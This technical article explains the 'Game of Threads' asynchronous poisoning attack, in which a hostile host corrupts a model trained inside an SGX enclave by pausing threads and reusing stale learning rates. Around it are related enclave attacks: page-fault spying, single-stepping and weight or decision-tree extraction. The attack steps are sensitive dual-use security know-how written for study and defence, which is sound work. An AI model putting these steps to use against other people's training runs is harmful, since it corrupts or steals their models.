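# Asynchronous Poisoning of Machine-Learning Models Trained Inside Trusted Execution Environments

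## What enclaves protect and how asynchronous training works

An asynchronous poisoning attack corrupts a machine-learning model during training solely by controlling when the training threads run, without altering the training data or code. A thread is one of several streams of instructions that a program executes side by side. *Game of Threads*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, introduced the attack at the computer-architecture conference ASPLOS in March 2020. The researchers targeted training inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that protects code and data even from the machine's own operating system. On a standard image-recognition task, they reduced a trained model's accuracy to that of an untrained one. In other runs, they made the model predict a label of their choosing up to about 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for an undisturbed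 model. To their knowledge, they were the first to show that a whole class of bug-free programs could lose its integrity inside a TEE.

Two design decisions, each reasonable on its own, together make the attack possible. TEEs of this kind leave thread scheduling to the operating system, and asynchronous training lets the order in which threads run affect the trained model.

### The enclave and the operating system around it

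Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues designed the attack for Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). An SGX programmer splits a program into an ordinary part and a protected region, the enclave. Other TEEs, such as AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX, protect an entire virtual machine instead. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that SGX-style enclaves are still more common in commercial use after a decade on the market, but it expects most new development to go into protected virtual machines. Manufacturers now restrict these features to their server processors.

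The basic mechanism has changed little since *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, described the original version. The processor sets aside a region of memory and blocks all access to it from outside an enclave, including access by the operating-system kernel, a hypervisor (the software that runs several operating systems on one machine) or a device on the system bus. The enclave's code and data are stored in 4 KB pages inside this region. Untrusted system software instructs the processor to copy in the initial code and data, which the processor hashes as they arrive. When loading ends, the processor stops accepting pages this way and fixes the hash, which becomes the enclave's measurement.

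Attestation lets a remote user check the measurement. The processor signs the measurement with a key held in the hardware, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key is genuine. The user compares the measurement with the hash she expects. If they match, she sets up an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave and sends her secret data through it. The machine's owner can load any program into an enclave, but the user will refuse to send data to a program she does not recognise.

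The signed evidence describes the enclave as it was at the start. Later versions of SGX let a running enclave add memory, and ANSSI points out that the measurement does not cover the contents of pages added this way. The measured code therefore has to check whatever it loads afterwards.

A thread enters the enclave through the EENTER instruction and leaves through EEXIT. *SmashEx* (2021), a paper on attacks through this boundary, also describes asynchronous exits, which the processor performs when a timer interrupt arrives or the thread touches a memory page that is not currently available (a page fault). The processor saves the thread's registers in a reserved area inside the enclave, replaces their contents with synthetic values, and hands control to the operating system. The operating system cannot read or change the saved state, but it controls when, or whether, the thread resumes from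 where it stopped.

Untrusted software can force such a pause at any time, and *S-FaaS* (2018), an SGX design for cloud functions, presents this as intended behaviour. According to *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020), the untrusted kernel also swaps the enclave's pages in and out and assigns its threads to processor cores. (Page faults also reveal which pages an enclave touches.) SGX removes the operating system from the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold, but for compatibility it still lets the operating system allocate the machine's resources. An ordinary operating system switches its processors among all waiting threads every few milliseconds, as Costan and Devadas explain, and it schedules enclave threads in the same way. It can use this same control to hold an enclave thread back for an hour.

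### Training with one thread and with many

Most modern models learn by stochastic gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are, and training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, so as to reduce the loss. At each step the algorithm draws a minibatch, a small random sample of training examples. It computes the gradient g, which gives the direction in which the loss on that sample rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little the other way:

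θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α·g(θ(t))

The factor α is the learning rate. Practitioners usually lower it in stages, so that early updates make large changes to the parameters and later ones make small adjustments. In the version Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe, α starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold after every fixed number of epochs (complete passes through the training data). They note that this algorithm is deterministic when the random seed is counted among its inputs, so the same data, settings and seed always give the same parameters.

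The trouble with the algorithm is speed, since every step has to wait for the one before it. Asynchronous training removes the wait. Several worker threads share one copy of θ. Each reads the parameters, computes a gradient on its own minibatch and subtracts the result from the shared copy, without asking whether other threads have changed the parameters in the meantime. Often they have. The update then takes the form

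θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α·g(θ(s)), with s ≤ t

where θ(s) is the state that the thread read before it began computing. When s is smaller than t, the update is stale, and t − s measures how stale.

For example, two threads, A and B, might both read θ(0). A finishes first and produces θ(1) = θ(0) − α·g(θ(0)). B then subtracts its own gradient and produces θ(2) = θ(1) − α·g(θ(0)), where a sequential run would have used g(θ(1)). B's update moves the model a second time in a direction that was right at θ(0) but may be somewhat wrong at θ(1), so the model can overshoot.

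With a lag of one step this hardly matters. With a long lag it can matter a great deal, and Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov (2018), in *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory*, worked out a case simple enough to follow by hand. The model is a single number x and the loss is ½x², so the minimum lies at 0 and the gradient, leaving out random noise, is x itself. Each ordinary step multiplies x by (1 − α). Let both threads read x(0), and let the scheduler then halt B while A takes τ steps. When B finally applies the gradient it computed at the beginning, the result is

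x(τ+1) = ((1 − α)^τ − α)·x(0)

With α = 0.1 and x(0) = 1, A brings x down to about 0.005 after 50 steps. B's one update then moves x to about −0.095, as far from the minimum as it was after about 22 steps. More steps by A beforehand would not help, because however close A brings x to 0, B's update leaves it about 0.1 away.

If training continues, x shrinks again and the harm is lost time. Alistarh and colleagues studied this kind of harm and proved that, with a fixed learning rate, an adversarial scheduler can slow convergence by a factor proportional to the delay. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues cite this as the closest earlier work but say theirs differs because it damages the final model. In the one-number example, which harm occurs depends on when training stops. If B's update is the last one, the user receives −0.095.

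Asynchronous training still works, and is widely used, because ordinary schedulers do not behave like this. The founding result came from *HOGWILD!* (Niu, Recht and colleagues, 2011), which ran gradient descent on many processors without locks. Each processor changes one parameter at a time by atomic addition, which the hardware completes as a single indivisible step. A late thread can therefore add an outdated correction, but it cannot overwrite other threads' updates with an old copy of the model.

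Their proof that the method converges covers convex problems, in which the loss has a single valley, and it rests on two further conditions. The data must be sparse, so that each training example touches only a few parameters. And the lag between computing a gradient and applying it must never exceed some bound τ. Compared with a sequential run, the number of updates that the proof calls for grows by roughly the factor

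1 + 6τρ + 6τ²Ω√Δ

where Ω is the largest number of parameters that any one example touches, ρ the largest share of examples that overlap with any single example, and Δ the largest share that touch any single parameter. With τ = 0 the factor is 1. With sparse data ρ and Δ are tiny, and the factor stays close to 1 for a modest lag. Niu and colleagues take τ to be proportional to the number of processors, and conclude that little is lost while that number stays below the fourth root of the number of parameters. For a hundred million parameters the limit would be about a hundred processors. If one thread can lag by the length of the whole run, the term in τ² swamps everything else and the guarantee is worth nothing.

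The proof does not cover deep neural networks, because their loss is not convex and their updates are rarely sparse. The evidence that asynchronous training works for them is mainly practical. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point to Google's Downpour and Microsoft's Project Adam, which trained deep networks asynchronously on tens to thousands of processors. The informal explanation is again that threads run at similar speeds, so on average each gradient comes from a recent state of the model.

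Alistarh and colleagues use a known result that, with n threads, an update overlaps with at most 2n others on average, however the scheduler behaves. The maximum is limited only by the length of the run. An adversary can therefore put a single thread to sleep for most of training without pushing the average above 2n. One reason the paper gives for asynchronous training being fast in practice is that nobody sets the delays adversarially.

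The learning rate can go out of date, as the gradient can. Niu and colleagues' scheme for lowering the learning rate guards against this by having all threads finish a stage before the rate drops, though they may not have had an adversary in mind. The PyTorch example code that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues used in their experiments does not make threads wait for each other in this way.

### Outsourced training on a hostile machine

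The attack targets a user who wants to train a model on her data using computers rented from a cloud provider she does not trust. She submits an untrained model and a training set. The training code is public, for instance PyTorch or another open-source framework, while the data and the trained parameters are private. She asks for enclaves for privacy and asynchronous training for speed. The adversary controls the operating system and all other privileged software on the machine, and wants to damage or bias her model.

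*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018), an SGX-based system for machine learning as a service, uses such a design. It spreads the work over several training enclaves, each with its own portion of the user's data, and adds another enclave as a parameter server, which holds the shared copy of the parameters. The training enclaves and the parameter server first attest to one another and open encrypted channels. The server then sends every training enclave a random number that identifies it. The user attests each training enclave in turn and compares the numbers they return to make sure that they all use the same server. The server checks that all the training enclaves are dealing with the same user. The user sends the data only after these checks, which are needed because SGX does not stop a host from starting extra copies of an enclave and steering traffic to the wrong one.

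During training, a separate thread in each training enclave sleeps for a set time, sends the enclave's accumulated changes to the parameter server, receives the current parameters, and sleeps again. It never coordinates with the thread that does the computing. The fixed interval keeps the provider's code from signalling secrets through the timing of messages. Chiron relies on the host for this timing. Hunt and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that the host cannot see the training data, so the schedule it picks cannot depend on the data. This is a fair argument about secrecy, except for the leak through page faults, which they list among Chiron's limitations. It does not address how a badly chosen schedule affects the model.

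Measurements by Hunt and colleagues suggest that the exchange schedule affects accuracy even when the host is honest. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, with eight enclaves on one machine. When every enclave fetched fresh parameters just before each training step and sent its changes straight afterwards, the model classified 88.28% of the test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 86.66% with exchanges at a fixed rate of three per average step, and to 81.09% with one per average step. They attribute the loss, about seven percentage points at the slower rate, to staleness.

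In Chiron, unlike in the setting of *Game of Threads*, the code that designs the model belongs to the service provider and is hidden from the user. A sandbox keeps this code from leaking the user's data, and the training framework is public and attested. A malicious provider could simply choose bad settings instead of manipulating threads. Hunt and colleagues explicitly exclude from their threat model a provider who skips the training or delivers an inaccurate model, and they expect the user to test the model on data she has held back. Chiron is therefore better evidence that people build asynchronous training systems from enclaves than that anyone promised the resulting model would be correct.

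This kind of setup does stop ordinary data poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training set. Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022), in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, give the example of adding records with wrong labels chosen to shift the boundaries that a classifier learns, which can also plant a backdoor. A hostile host has little chance of doing this to an attested enclave. Data that the user sends over the encrypted channel arrive unaltered or fail the integrity check. Data too large for enclave memory can be stored outside it if each item has a signed hash that the enclave verifies when reading it; Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues built their SGX prototype this way. If the host supplies a public dataset from a local copy, the enclave can check it against a hash signed by the dataset's distributor. A hash shows only that the data have not changed since signing, so the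 enclave will still train on data that were poisoned earlier.

### Two senses of integrity

"Integrity" has two meanings here. Integrity of code and data means that no unauthorized party altered the program or its data. Integrity of the result means that the trained model is one that an honest run of the algorithm would have produced.

Enclaves promise integrity of code and data. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the industry body the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines a TEE by three properties, which are confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. The two integrity properties mean that unauthorised parties cannot add, remove or alter data or code in use. The paper concludes from these properties that the computations are "actually the correct computations" and that one can trust their results. ANSSI similarly describes the promise of the technology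 as running code remotely and getting the expected result even if the operating system is compromised.

For sequential training, these properties are enough to ensure that a finished run produces the correct parameters. The parameters depend only on the code, data, settings and seed, all of which the enclave can protect. A hostile operating system can slow or kill the run, but it cannot change the result. In asynchronous training, the parameters also depend on the order in which threads read and write them, and the operating system controls that order. Attestation cannot verify the order because it does not yet exist when the enclave is measured. The model can therefore differ from the one the user should have received, even if the code and data are exactly what she sent.

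The algorithm allows any interleaving of threads, so even a poisoned model is a legitimate output of the attested code, and no attestation report would flag the attack. But the arguments that the algorithm converges don't cover every interleaving. They assume a bounded lag, or threads of roughly equal speed. An honest run is better understood as one in which the scheduler's choices are unrelated to their effect on the model. Such a scheduler could in principle leave one thread asleep through most of training and wake it for the final update, but this is unlikely. The integrity of the result is therefore a matter of probability once training is asynchronous, and the user has no single correct set of parameters to compare hers against.

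The gap is easy to overlook because pausing a thread looks like a different, less serious kind of attack. The Confidential Computing Consortium places attacks on availability, such as denial of service, outside the threat model of current TEEs, and Hunt and colleagues likewise exclude an operating system that refuses to schedule trusted code. Each pause in an asynchronous poisoning attack is a small denial of service to one thread, but in asynchronous training these pauses also corrupt the resulting model.

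ANSSI advises users not to rely on confidential computing against a provider they consider hostile, and following that advice would keep many of them out of this situation. Yet the agency also calls protection from an untrusted hypervisor the core value of the technology, and a host that misuses its scheduler is the kind of attacker enclaves are sold to resist.

The attack acts on training. Scheduling alone does not change the weights of a finished model that only answers queries, because answering a query reads the weights without writing to them. In Chiron, the user attaches the hash of her model to every query, and the enclave checks it against the loaded model before replying. If the host pauses a thread while the model is answering, the answer is delayed but stays the same, as long as the query code has no timing bug of its own. Mo and colleagues mention accuracy loss through thread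 scheduling in a passage that ends with the integrity of inference, the stage at which a model answers queries. That term describes only the symptom of the attack in *Game of Threads*, where the wrong answers appear at inference but come from weights damaged during training. A deployed model becomes exposed again if its owner updates it on new data with asynchronous threads.

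## What an adversary outside the enclave can control and observe

Papers on SGX assume two kinds of adversary. One controls the operating system, and through it thread scheduling, interrupts and the page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory. This is the usual SGX attacker, and the one Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues assume. The other controls only threads in the host application, the ordinary process that contains the enclave. This adversary can call the enclave's functions at any time and with any arguments, but the operating system is uncompromised.

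The line between the two adversaries is not always clear. *COIN Attacks* (Khandaker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) also gives its attacker control of the operating system, but lets it act on the enclave only through the enclave's defined calls, so the weaker adversary could carry out every attack in the paper. The difference matters a great deal for defences, because checking every call into an enclave does not prevent the operating system from putting a thread to sleep.

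### Pausing and ending threads

The operating system can pause an enclave thread by interrupting it and not rescheduling it. It can also wait until the thread accesses an unavailable page and then delay the return from the page fault, as the SGX prototype of the poisoning attack does. When the thread resumes, nothing in its own state shows how long it was paused.

Enclave code could detect that a thread had been paused by reading a clock that the host cannot falsify, or by using AEX-Notify, a newer processor feature that runs a handler inside the enclave when a thread resumes after an interruption. The PyTorch code that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked has no such check. The other workers cannot detect the pause either, because a paused worker looks the same to them as a slow one.

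Pausing a thread does not by itself reveal anything about the data. However, the adversary knows the training code and usually the learning-rate decay schedule, which is often hard-coded. It also sees the program's system calls and when threads finish. From this information it can estimate how far training has progressed and choose when to pause and resume a thread.

Ending a thread takes more care. If the operating system never resumes it, the main program waits forever for its workers to finish, and the user receives no model. The adversary must stop the thread in a way that lets the program continue. In the PyTorch code, each worker is a separate process, and the operating system can send it a termination signal right after its last harmful update. The only trace is a warning about a leaked semaphore, a synchronisation object that the terminated process never released, and the operating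 system can hide that warning.

For threads inside an enclave, the same technique requires a handler that lets a terminated thread exit cleanly. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues assume that the training program has one, since large systems such as Project Adam already tolerate failed workers. If the program has no such handler, the adversary would need another way to end the run at the right moment.

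### Watching which pages an enclave touches

The processor encrypts an enclave's memory, but the operating system controls the page tables. This allows a simple form of spying called a controlled channel, which Xu, Cui and Peinado introduced in 2015. The adversary marks a page as unavailable. When the enclave thread next touches that page, the processor stops the thread and reports the fault to the operating system. The adversary records which page it was, makes the page available again and lets the thread continue.

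The contents of the pages stay secret, but the adversary can see the order in which the thread accesses them. Each fault is a definite event, so the record has no noise. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers have used such records to extract text, images and complete cryptographic keys from enclaves.

Page faults locate an enclave's memory access only to within a 4 KB page. They also reveal only the first of several accesses in a row to the same page, because the processor caches recent address translations and does not consult the page tables again. A loop that stays on one page of code and one page of data therefore causes no faults after its first iteration. Adversaries can get around this second limit by reading the bits that the processor sets in the page tables whenever it uses a page. Reading them causes no fault, so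 enclave code has even less to detect.

How much the adversary can learn from page accesses depends on how the program lays out its data. An image takes up about 3 KB in CIFAR-10, close to one page, and about 150 KB in the larger ImagenetLite set, so an access to a given page reveals which image the worker is reading. If the adversary knows the images' labels, it can count how many examples of one label a worker has just drawn for its minibatch. The page fault that reveals the access also stops the worker at that point. Spreadsheet rows, at perhaps a hundred bytes each, would share their pages with dozens of others, so the adversary would need a finer channel, such as the processor's caches, to tell them apart.

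Intel does not treat this as a defect in SGX. Spielman and colleagues note that Intel explicitly makes developers responsible for avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets. Developers know what that means for cryptographic keys, but it is less obvious that the order in which a training program picks its images needs the same care. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues remark that people do not normally consider this order sensitive.

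### Interrupting after every instruction

SGX-Step, an open-source research framework, gives the operating system much finer control. It sets the processor's timer to interrupt the enclave almost as soon as the enclave resumes, so that the enclave completes at most one instruction before it stops again. Sometimes it completes none, which the operating system can detect from the marks in the page tables. The operating system can therefore list the pages the enclave visited and count exactly how many instructions it executed on each. With these counts, the operating system can distinguish two paths through the same function, both on one page, if one is a single instruction longer.

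Spielman and colleagues report that researchers have also demonstrated single-stepping and page tracking on AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX, where a hypervisor takes the place of the operating system. They also report that Intel has acknowledged that perfect single-stepping of enclaves is possible.

This attack interrupts the enclave at nearly every instruction, which is hard to mistake for normal operation. Some defences look for suspicious interrupt rates, though Spielman and colleagues warn that such detectors are error-prone and raise false alarms. Poisoning requires far fewer interruptions. The adversary must stop a worker only once to hold it back, and needs roughly one page fault per image to count the images with a given label.

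### Calling the enclave at the wrong moment

The remaining power belongs to both adversaries. A host program starts a function inside the enclave through an ECALL. The enclave uses an OCALL to leave for a moment and ask the host for a service, such as reading a file. Khandaker and colleagues sort the abuses of this interface into four kinds, whose initials spell COIN: concurrent calls from several threads, calls in an unexpected order, manipulated inputs, and nested calls, in which the host responds to an OCALL by making a new ECALL. (The caller also sets part of the processor's register state, which other attacks use to corrupt floating-point results.)

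SGX does not enforce an order on the calls that the host makes into an enclave. The enclave's configuration limits how many threads can be inside at once, but the enclave code must use its own locks and track earlier calls to enforce any other restriction. The code also has no independent evidence of who made a call or why. For example, an SGX version of the SQLite database offers calls to open a database, run a query and close the database. If the host closes the database and then runs a query, the enclave uses memory that it has already freed.

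An adversary that calls into the enclave learns whatever it returns. This should be only what the designer meant to release, but a careless program can expose everything. For example, the SGX version of the encryption library mbedTLS sent data in a loop and trusted the host to report how many bytes had been sent. By reporting a false number, the host could push the loop past the end of the buffer and make it send the enclave's entire memory.

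Khandaker and colleagues built a tool that emulates enclave code under the first three kinds of abuse, leaving nested calls for later. They ran it on ten popular open-source projects and found 52 vulnerabilities, of which 41 involved manipulated inputs, six unexpected order and five concurrency. Five of the vulnerabilities were in Intel's wrapper for OpenSSL rather than in OpenSSL itself. They explain that libraries usually rely on their callers to use them correctly, and that moving a library into an enclave turns those callers into potential attackers.

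Only a small part of this list concerns timing. An adversary limited to calls can delay a thread only when the thread leaves the enclave on an OCALL. The thread then stays outside until the host function returns, and the host can postpone that return indefinitely. If a training program fetched every minibatch through an OCALL, the adversary could pause the thread at each step.

A host application that ignores the defined interface can go further, even on an honest operating system. After an interrupt, a short piece of host code runs and executes the instruction that resumes the enclave. A malicious host can replace that code and leave the thread waiting. It cannot choose the exact instruction at which the thread stops, because that depends on when ordinary timer interrupts arrive. But the crudest poisoning, which keeps one worker asleep from early in the run until near the end, would not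 need such precision. A claim that a tool protects "the enclave interface" therefore depends on whether the term covers only the calls or also resumption, paging and interrupts.

### Observation on current processors

Two recent studies show that an adversary can still see enough to steal a trained model that answers queries inside a TEE. Neither attack interferes with training.

Spielman and colleagues targeted a small neural network that ran in an SGX enclave and estimated insurance costs from eleven inputs. Each neuron in its first layer multiplied the inputs by secret weights, added a secret bias and passed the sum to an exponential activation function. The SGX library's exponential function returns early if the sum exceeds about 88.72, because the result would be too large to represent. By single-stepping the enclave and counting instructions, the adversary could tell whether each neuron's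 sum exceeded this threshold.

It then varied one input, halving the range each time, until the sum lay almost exactly on the threshold. This gave one equation:

w₁·i₁ + w₂·i₂ + … + w₁₁·i₁₁ + b ≈ 88.72

where the inputs i are the adversary's own choice and the weights w and the bias b are unknown. With twelve unknowns per neuron, twelve such equations are enough, provided that they do not all use the same threshold. (The function has others, for instance where the result becomes too small to represent.)

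In this way Spielman and colleagues recovered all 1,200 weights and biases in the first layer. Twenty search steps per parameter brought the average error below 1%, though the worst error was still more than 500 times the average. Further steps reduced both. They had less success with deeper layers. In a second network, they collected 35 equations for a neuron with only five unknowns but could not solve them because the equations did not reveal the signs.

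*TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich et al., 2026) steals decision trees, which classify an input by comparing one feature with a threshold at each node and branching left or right. An adversary who sees the branches can reconstruct the tree by changing one feature at a time until a node's branch flips, which identifies the feature that node tests, and then narrowing down the threshold with a binary search.

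The Intel attack used a Xeon 6520P, a current server chip. It read the branches from a register that records the last 194 branches taken and still holds traces of the enclave's execution after the enclave exits. The AMD attack targeted a virtual machine (VM) protected by SEV on an EPYC 7763, an older chip. It tracked pages to find the right moment, then single-stepped the VM while reading the processor's performance counters.

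Run outside any TEE, their reconstruction procedure matched the predictions of all ten test trees perfectly, using between 55 and 20,632 queries per tree. On the Xeon, leaving the enclave overwrites more than half of the branch record, and what remains covers trees up to eleven nodes deep. Six of the ten test trees are deeper. Leakage also depends on how a library is compiled. OpenCV leaked enough for the SGX attack only in debug builds, but one of its release builds was vulnerable to the attack on SEV. Mlpack, another machine-learning library, leaked on SGX even in some optimised builds.

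The AMD result is the closer parallel to poisoning because it relies on page tracking. The Intel result shows that a new server processor still leaks an enclave's control flow, but through branch history rather than page faults. Page-fault attacks probably still work on SGX, because they depend on the operating system managing the enclave's pages, not on a flaw in a particular chip.

### Races by accident and races by design

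Adversaries used scheduling against enclaves before anyone applied it to training. AsyncShock, an attack from 2016, targeted programs with synchronisation bugs. For example, a program may check a value and use it a few instructions later without preventing another thread from changing it in between. On an ordinary machine, the second thread rarely changes the value during that gap. AsyncShock forced faults on enclave pages to stop one thread inside the gap and let the other run. It could then exploit such bugs to take over the enclave's control flow or bypass its access checks.

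*Controlled Data Races in Enclaves* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2023) generalised the idea. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. In normal software, data races appear at random and are hard to reproduce. In an enclave, the adversary can produce them at will by starting a second thread, calling into the enclave and holding both threads until their accesses collide. This works even on a program meant to run on a single thread, if the configuration allows more. In their end-to-end demonstration, Chen and colleagues read the position of the enclave threads with a debugging instruction that does not work on production enclaves. They left inferring the position through side channels to future work.

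To find such races, they wrote SGXRacer, which analyses an enclave's compiled code without running it. The tool assumes that any call into the enclave may run at the same time as any other, or as a second copy of itself. It then examines every pair of accesses to a shared variable, and reports a race if three conditions hold:

- At least one of the two accesses is a write.
- The two threads hold no lock in common at that point.
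- The order in which the threads acquired their locks does not rule out that both reach these points together.

Chen and colleagues ran SGXRacer on four SGX development kits and eight open-source applications. After they removed 53 false positives, 1,780 data races remained, involving 476 shared variables. Not every race is exploitable, and they examined six by hand. One was in a deep-learning application that kept its network in an unprotected global variable, so a second call could replace the network with the adversary's own. Another let one thread keep resetting a random-number generator's seed, which made the output predictable.

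These are all mistakes that a programmer can correct with a lock or, if the program needs only one thread, by limiting it to one. Of the 73 projects that Chen and colleagues first collected, 29 had this limit and were safe from the attack. Asynchronous training in a single enclave needs several threads, so it cannot use the limit. Its races are also deliberate, since HOGWILD! leaves out locks and allows races in order to run faster.

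Suppose SGXRacer analyzed a simple version of such code, in which the parameters sit in one shared array and each worker has one instruction that reads the array to compute a gradient and another that updates it. Of the three possible pairs of instructions, the tool would dismiss two reads, since neither is a write. It would flag a read in one thread against an update in another, and also two simultaneous updates. Because SGXRacer identifies such an array by the place in the program that allocates it, a model with a hundred million parameters would appear as a single variable with two races.

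Both reports would be correct but not much help, because the same two races exist when an honest scheduler runs the program and training goes well. The tool examines code, so it can't detect an attack carried out through the schedule.

Suppose the developer tries to silence the warnings by adding a lock. Each worker takes the lock to read the parameters, releases it, computes its gradient, and takes the lock again to apply the update. Every access now holds the same lock, so the tool would report nothing. Yet the adversary can still pause a worker between the read and the update, while it holds no lock, and release it an hour later with an outdated gradient. The atomic additions in the original HOGWILD! have the same weakness. (SGXRacer might misread them in any case, because it takes some atomic instructions for home-made locks.)

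To close the gap, a worker would have to hold the lock from the read to the update, but then only one worker could train at a time, which defeats the purpose of using several. Even then, a worker that sleeps before taking the lock could still wake up and apply a learning rate that the others stopped using long ago, because each worker in the PyTorch code keeps its own copy of the rate. No other thread accesses that copy, so there is no race on it for a detector to find.

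## Attacks that reuse an outdated learning rate

A worker lowers its learning rate only after completing a set number of its own epochs, so a worker that is paused while the others lower theirs resumes with the old, higher rate. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues built two attacks on this. The indiscriminate attack aims only to make the model worse, so the adversary can pause a worker at any point before the first drop in the rate. In the focused attack, the adversary waits to pause a worker until it has drawn a minibatch with unusually many examples of one label, then uses the old rate to push the model towards that label. They call the paused worker an attack thread, although it runs the same unmodified code as the others.

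### A worker that misses two decays

In the experiments, the learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.01 at epoch 150 and to 0.001 at epoch 250. The adversary pauses one worker during the first 150 epochs, perhaps at the start, and lets the others train. After epoch 250, the other workers multiply their gradients by 0.001. The adversary then releases the paused worker, which still multiplies its gradient by 0.1, a factor 100 times as large.

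Whether the gradient is also out of date depends on where the worker stopped. If it stopped before reading the parameters, it reads the current ones when it resumes and computes a fresh gradient. If it had already computed a gradient, its first update applies the old rate to a gradient computed from a barely trained model. Later updates use fresh gradients but still apply the old rate.

The worker can make many such updates. If it stopped in its first epoch, it still has almost 150 epochs of training left at a learning rate of 0.1. The attack needs training to continue while one worker lags far behind, so making all workers wait for each other at the end of every epoch would prevent it.

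### Why the old rate overshoots

It may seem odd that a rate of 0.1 could ruin a model that trained at that rate for 150 epochs. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues explain the damage as an overshoot: the update points the right way but goes too far, past the minimum and up the other side. A model with a single parameter x shows when this happens. Let the loss be ½λx², where λ is the curvature, a measure of how steeply the sides of the valley rise. The gradient is λx, and one update gives

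x(t+1) = (1 − αλ)·x(t)

With λ = 1, as in the example from Alistarh and colleagues above, an update at the old rate of α = 0.1 multiplies x by 0.9 and brings it closer to the minimum. The old rate does no harm there if the gradient is fresh, and the damage in that example came from the old gradient. With λ = 200, each update at α = 0.001 multiplies x by 0.8, and training converges quickly. At α = 0.1 the factor is −19, so if x is 0.01, one late update moves it to −0.19 and a second moves it to 3.61.

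An update moves x further from the minimum whenever α exceeds 2/λ. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the same limit for a quadratic loss with many parameters, where λ is the largest curvature in any direction. It adds that large networks often exceed this limit without becoming unstable. The limit allows a curvature of up to 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, and up to 2,000 at 0.001.

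Later research suggests that when the learning rate is cut, curvature rises towards the higher limit that the lower rate allows. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports experiments that computed each gradient from the whole training set. After a cut in the middle of training, the largest curvature began to rise at once, and stopped rising only when it reached the new limit or training ended. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) reports a similar result for minibatch training, where it measures the curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient, averaged over minibatches. After a cut in the rate, this average dipped, then climbed towards the new limit. Raising the rate instead made the loss spike.

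This suggests a plausible explanation. By epoch 350, the model has probably settled in a part of the loss surface too sharply curved for a learning rate of 0.1, although that rate suited the regions it passed through earlier. This is an inference, since Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues did not measure curvature, and Andreyev and Beneventano trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with a squared-error loss.

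Noise also does some damage, even in a flat valley. A minibatch never represents the data perfectly, so its gradient is rarely zero at the minimum, and the old rate magnifies this error a hundredfold as well. With λ = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, honest updates at 0.001 keep x about 0.02 from the minimum, and one late update moves it by about 0.1. However many updates the worker makes at 0.1, x typically stays about 0.23 from the minimum, where it hovered before the first decay. Noise alone could therefore undo the fine-tuning of the last 200 epochs, but it could hardly return a model to the accuracy it had before training, so curvature probably causes most of the damage.

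Curvature also explains why several malicious updates do much more damage than one. In the sharp valley, each late update multiplies the distance from the minimum by 19 and the loss by 361. Andreyev and Beneventano proved a similar result for minibatch training on a locally quadratic loss. Once the curvature is far enough above the limit, the average squared size of the gradients grows exponentially. The first malicious update starts from the smallest gradients, because a trained model gets most examples right and, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, correct predictions produce gradients near zero. That update increases the model's errors, which produce a larger gradient for the next update to multiply by the same outdated learning rate of 0.1.

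Many training programs use momentum, which adds a share β of the previous step to the next. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that with small batches momentum lowers the curvature at which training settles, from 2/α to about 2(1 − β)/α, or a tenth of the value without momentum for the common choice β = 0.9. With large batches momentum raises this curvature instead, and ordinary CIFAR-10 training often falls between the two cases. It is therefore hard to say in general how momentum would change the attack. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report figures only for an optimiser that applies the same learning rate to every parameter, though they say the attacks also work with Adam, which adjusts the step for each parameter separately.

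### Accuracy after each malicious update

The researchers trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 unseen validation images. Both sets contain equal numbers of images for each of the ten labels. After 350 epochs, the model classified over 90% of the validation images correctly at every batch size they tried. They saved this model and let an attack thread apply its updates directly to the saved copy, so they did not have to repeat the whole training run for every test.

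With ordinary minibatches and a single attack thread, accuracy fell with every malicious update. It usually took several updates for the model to diverge, defined as accuracy below 15%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The damaged model also predicted some labels, determined by chance, far more often than others.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues plot one representative run with up to three malicious updates, without an average or a spread, so the usual number of updates needed is known only roughly. Fewer updates damaged LeNet-5, a much smaller network, more severely and more reliably. They take this as a sign that the larger network is more robust, but two networks are not enough to establish a trend, and both are tiny by current standards. If larger models do need more malicious updates, that alone would not be much of an obstacle, because an attack thread can make tens of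 thousands of them at the old learning rate.

### Timing the attack for the end of training

If honest workers are still training when the attack thread makes its update, the loss jumps and then starts to fall again. Fourteen honest updates at a learning rate of 0.001 undo one late update in the sharp valley with λ = 200. Real networks also recover from this kind of shock. When Andreyev and Beneventano raised the learning rate and kept it high, the loss spiked and training then settled down again. An attack made too early therefore has no lasting effect unless it does enough damage to make the model diverge for good.

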